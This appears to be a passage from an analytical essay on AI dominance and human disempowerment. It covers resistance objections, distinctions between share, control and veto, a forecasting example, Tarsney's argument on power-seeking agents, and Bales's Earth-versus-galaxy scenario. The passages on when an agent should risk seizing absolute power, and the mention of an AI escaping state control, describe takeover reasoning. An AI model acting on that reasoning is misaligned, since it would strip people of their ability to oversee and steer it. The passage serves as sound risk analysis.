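Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario leaves out organised resistance. Every feedback loop in *Gradual Disempowerment* makes the problem worse, yet people have often fought technologies that threatened their living. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

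He also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". The European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions, and he expects AI to spread through them at different speeds and with different results.

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the problem and stop it. They answer that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it became dangerous. In Jedlička's view, they assume that the security forces would succeed, and they say too little about the conflict itself.

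His examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. He acknowledges that the direct effect of these revolts was often short-lived. In the Luddites' case, Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and the textile industry kept mechanising. Those soldiers were human, so the government had the very dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues think protects people.

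Resistance would be most likely to succeed early, while governments still needed human workers and soldiers. But if people were getting richer, as they would be in relative disempowerment, many would see little reason to protest until they had lost that leverage. The possibility of resistance therefore makes a permanent loss of influence less likely, but how much less depends on whether people recognise the danger in time. Differences between countries may also help, since disempowerment wouldn't be global if one country kept people in charge. But that country would have to be able to compete with others that had handed more work to AI.

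### What would take away the ability to steer

If some party permanently controlled the decisions that set humanity's course, humanity would by definition have lost the ability to steer, which is the catastrophe in question. The controller might consult people and do what they asked, but it could stop whenever it liked.

A permanent veto over every change of course is also enough for a catastrophe, because people could change direction only if the holder agreed. A veto over something narrower, such as new power stations, would leave them free to change direction in other ways.

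A majority share is not sufficient for a catastrophe as long as people keep the parliaments, courts and armies that could tax or confiscate it. Shaping the long run is not sufficient either, because a constitution can affect a country for centuries and still leave later generations free to amend it.

Humanity could lose its ability to steer without any party having any of these kinds of dominance. In the earlier example, ten companies stop checking their AI systems' decisions because customers buy from whoever is cheapest. None of the ten holds most of the market, controls the result, can block the others or makes much difference by itself. If the same thing happened in every industry and government, and nobody could reverse it, people would lose the ability to steer without any party gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* allows for this case because it does not require AI to gain control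 for people to lose it.

### The cost of treating share as control

Invented numbers can show how far an equivocation might distort a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems come to hold a majority of the world's resources | 0.6 |
| If so, they also control the decisions that set humanity's course | 0.3 |
| If both are true, their control is permanent | 0.5 |

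The probability that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 9 per cent. But if she uses "AI dominance" for both a majority share and permanent control, she may announce a 60 per cent chance of permanent AI control, which is more than six times the probability her estimates imply.

The 0.09 covers only cases where AI systems get a majority first. They might also gain permanent control without one, as the conquistadors' small forces suggest. If the forecaster gives that a probability of 0.1 in the cases without a majority, she should add 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, which brings the total to 0.13.

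Separating the steps also lets her see which evidence would change her estimate most. If she became certain that AI systems would hold a majority, the probability of permanent control by that route would rise only from 0.09 to 0.15. If instead Kulveit and colleagues' mechanism persuaded her to raise the chance of control from 0.3 to 0.8, the probability would rise from 0.09 to 0.24. If only Jedlička's objection persuaded her, and she cut the chance of permanence from 0.5 to 0.2, it would fall to about 0.04. A forecaster who uses "dominance" for all three claims could spend years collecting evidence about share and learn very little about the catastrophe she fears.

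### When an AI system would seek control

We would also have reason to raise the 0.3 if AI systems with a majority of resources would try to use them to gain control. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how well we could predict this if we knew nothing about a system's goals.

He imagines an agent with random goals that always takes the option with the best expected result by those goals. An agent has more power, in his sense, when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. Some agents will even take a risk to reach it.

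Real choices usually involve giving up one ability to gain another, and which ability is better then depends largely on the agent's goals. Tarsney proves this with an example, given here for four possible outcomes. An agent can have either a shield or a lever. The shield lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The lever lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of a sixth.

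One agent is happy with any outcome except a single terrible one, and another wants a single outcome and cares about nothing else. The table gives each agent's chance of being satisfied:

| | Shield | Lever | Absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy with three of the four | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Wants only one of the four | 33% | 50% | 100% |

The easily pleased agent would choose the shield and the demanding one would choose the lever. If we didn't know their goals, we couldn't predict both choices by ranking the devices by power. But absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, would give each agent all it could want. Power close to absolute is nearly as attractive, so we can predict that it would tempt almost any agent.

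Whether the agent acts on the temptation depends on the risk and on what it already has. Suppose failure would leave it with nothing it values and success would give it everything. If cooperation would get it 40 per cent of the way from the worst result to the best, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 40 per cent. If cooperation would get it 95 per cent of the way, it should try only if its chance of success is above 95 per cent.

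In a world with many strong rivals, even the strongest agent couldn't expect anything close to absolute power, and seeking more power would often be dangerous. Tarsney thinks his results would tell us relatively little about how AI systems would behave in such a world. His argument therefore best supports the step from share to control if a single system, or a group that acts as one, holds the majority and could plausibly overpower everyone else. It supports this step much less if the majority is split among thousands of competing systems.

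Developers try to choose the goals they train into AI systems, so Tarsney doesn't claim that those goals will be random. He is unsure how hard it will be to remove unwanted tendencies. But he notes that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

His notion of power is also weaker than control. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so timid that she would accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend has absolute power in his sense, because she can get any pizza she likes given how the others would actually behave, but she lacks control, because she would not get her way if they insisted on something else. An AI system might similarly get everything it wanted from people who never objected. It would have a reason to disempower them only once they wanted something different and would not give way.

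### Three ways to be disempowered

What happens to people after an AI system gains power depends on how it uses that power. Bales gives names to three forms of human disempowerment:

- **Domination** means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, Bales allows that this can be true even if the systems never use their power, though he concentrates on cases where they do.
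- **Incapacitation** means that people lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves, with enough food and shelter, close relationships and something meaningful to do.
- **Disenfranchisement** means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

People can suffer one of these without the others. A well-fed population that had to obey an AI police force would be dominated but not incapacitated. If AI systems used up the farmland but never gave anyone an order, people could starve without being dominated. If a human dictator used AI to rule the world, most people would lose their say, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still be shaping civilisation. Rendall and colleagues worry that the ruler could be either a state that wins the race to superintelligence or an AI system that escapes that state's control.

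Absolute disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, includes incapacitation. Relative disempowerment is closer to disenfranchisement, which could also make extinction more likely. People who want humanity to survive now make many important decisions, and humanity would lose that protection if AI systems without this concern made them instead.

Bales expects incapacitation and disenfranchisement mainly from systems with goals so far-reaching that more resources would always help achieve them. A system that only has to advise on a single share purchase within the next minute would have little use for the world's resources.

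### Earth for humans, the galaxy for AI

Bales describes a future in which people keep most of Earth's resources and build a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. The systems might leave Earth alone because they care a little about people, or because people have weapons that would deter an attack.

In this future, humanity has not gone extinct and people still control their own planet. But they have no say in nearly everything else that happens, so Bales counts them as disenfranchised. He leaves open whether they are also disempowered, because he thinks that depends partly on how bad this future would be. How bad it would be depends on whether the AI civilisation is morally good, and on whether morality is insatiable, meaning that it requires us to devote as many resources as possible to good ends.

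A theory of value can make these questions exact. Let x be humanity's share of a fixed stock of resources, such as everything in the galaxy, and let 1 stand for the most value that the future could hold. One theory makes value proportional to resources, so that it equals x. Another makes it x/(x + 0.001), which rises quickly at first and then levels off:

| Humanity's share | Value if proportional | Value if x/(x + 0.001) |
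|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |

If value is proportional to resources and humanity keeps 1 per cent of them, 99 per cent of the value is lost unless the other holders also produce some. For example, if AI systems got half as much value from each unit of resources as people would, the total would be 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about half of the maximum. If they got as much as people would, nothing would be lost. On the theory that value levels off as resources grow, humanity keeps about 91 per cent of the value with 1 per cent of the resources, even if the AI systems produce none.

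But Earth receives far less than 1 per cent of the galaxy's starlight, roughly one part in 10²⁰. At that share, x/(x + 0.001) is practically zero, just as x is. To give people on Earth 91 per cent of the possible value, the constant would have to be about 10⁻²¹ instead of 0.001. So someone who thinks that humanity would lose little in Bales's case can't rely only on the view that value levels off. She also has to believe that nearly everything worth having could happen on a single planet, or that the AI systems would create a good deal of value themselves.

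Value might also depend on autonomy, a person's capacity to decide the course of her own life, rather than on resources. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that no reward can make up for losing it. Food and shelter could not make up for slavery, though slave owners in the American South pointed to them and claimed that some slaves were happy. On this theory, people who truly governed themselves on Earth might keep most of what matters to them, while much richer people under AI rule would not. It would then matter why the AI systems left Earth alone. If people could defend the planet, they would be free, but if they relied on the systems' goodwill, they would be at the mercy of a power they could not resist.

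Our verdict on AI dominance might also differ before and after it comes about. Bales considers a society in which people and AI systems live together and the AI systems have most of the influence. This arrangement might be just if the AI systems mattered morally and greatly outnumbered people, but it would not follow that we should want to create such a society.

### What would lose most of the value

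If value is proportional to resources, most of it is lost when one party holds 99 per cent of the resources and does nothing worthwhile with them. But if a small share of resources is enough to produce nearly all the possible value, the same holding doesn't guarantee that loss, because others could still produce that value with what remains.

A veto can do as much damage as control of a large share of resources. Suppose a small state shot down every spacecraft that tried to leave Earth, forever. Nearly all the galaxy's resources would go unused, and if value is proportional to the resources used, most of the possible value would be lost.

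Control is not enough to make a catastrophe, because a party that controlled everything might use its position well. Long-run shaping is not enough either, since a lasting difference can be for the better. A catastrophe also doesn't require a dominant party of any kind. A thousand equal groups might race to settle the galaxy and use almost all the resources they found to compete with one another. None would hold more than a thousandth of the resources, control the outcome or be able to stop the race, and the waste would be much the same if any one of them were absent.

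### The answers together

In this table, "neither" means neither necessary nor sufficient. Where a cell gives a condition, that kind of dominance is sufficient if the condition holds, but not necessary.

| Kind of dominance | Extinction | Permanent loss of steering | Loss of most value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | neither | neither | sufficient if the share is nearly everything, value is proportional to resources and the holder produces almost none |
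| Control | neither | sufficient if it is permanent and covers the decisions that set humanity's course | neither |
| Veto | neither | sufficient if it is permanent and covers every change of course | sufficient if the holder keeps most resources out of use for ever and value is proportional to resources |
| Long-run shaping | neither | neither | neither |
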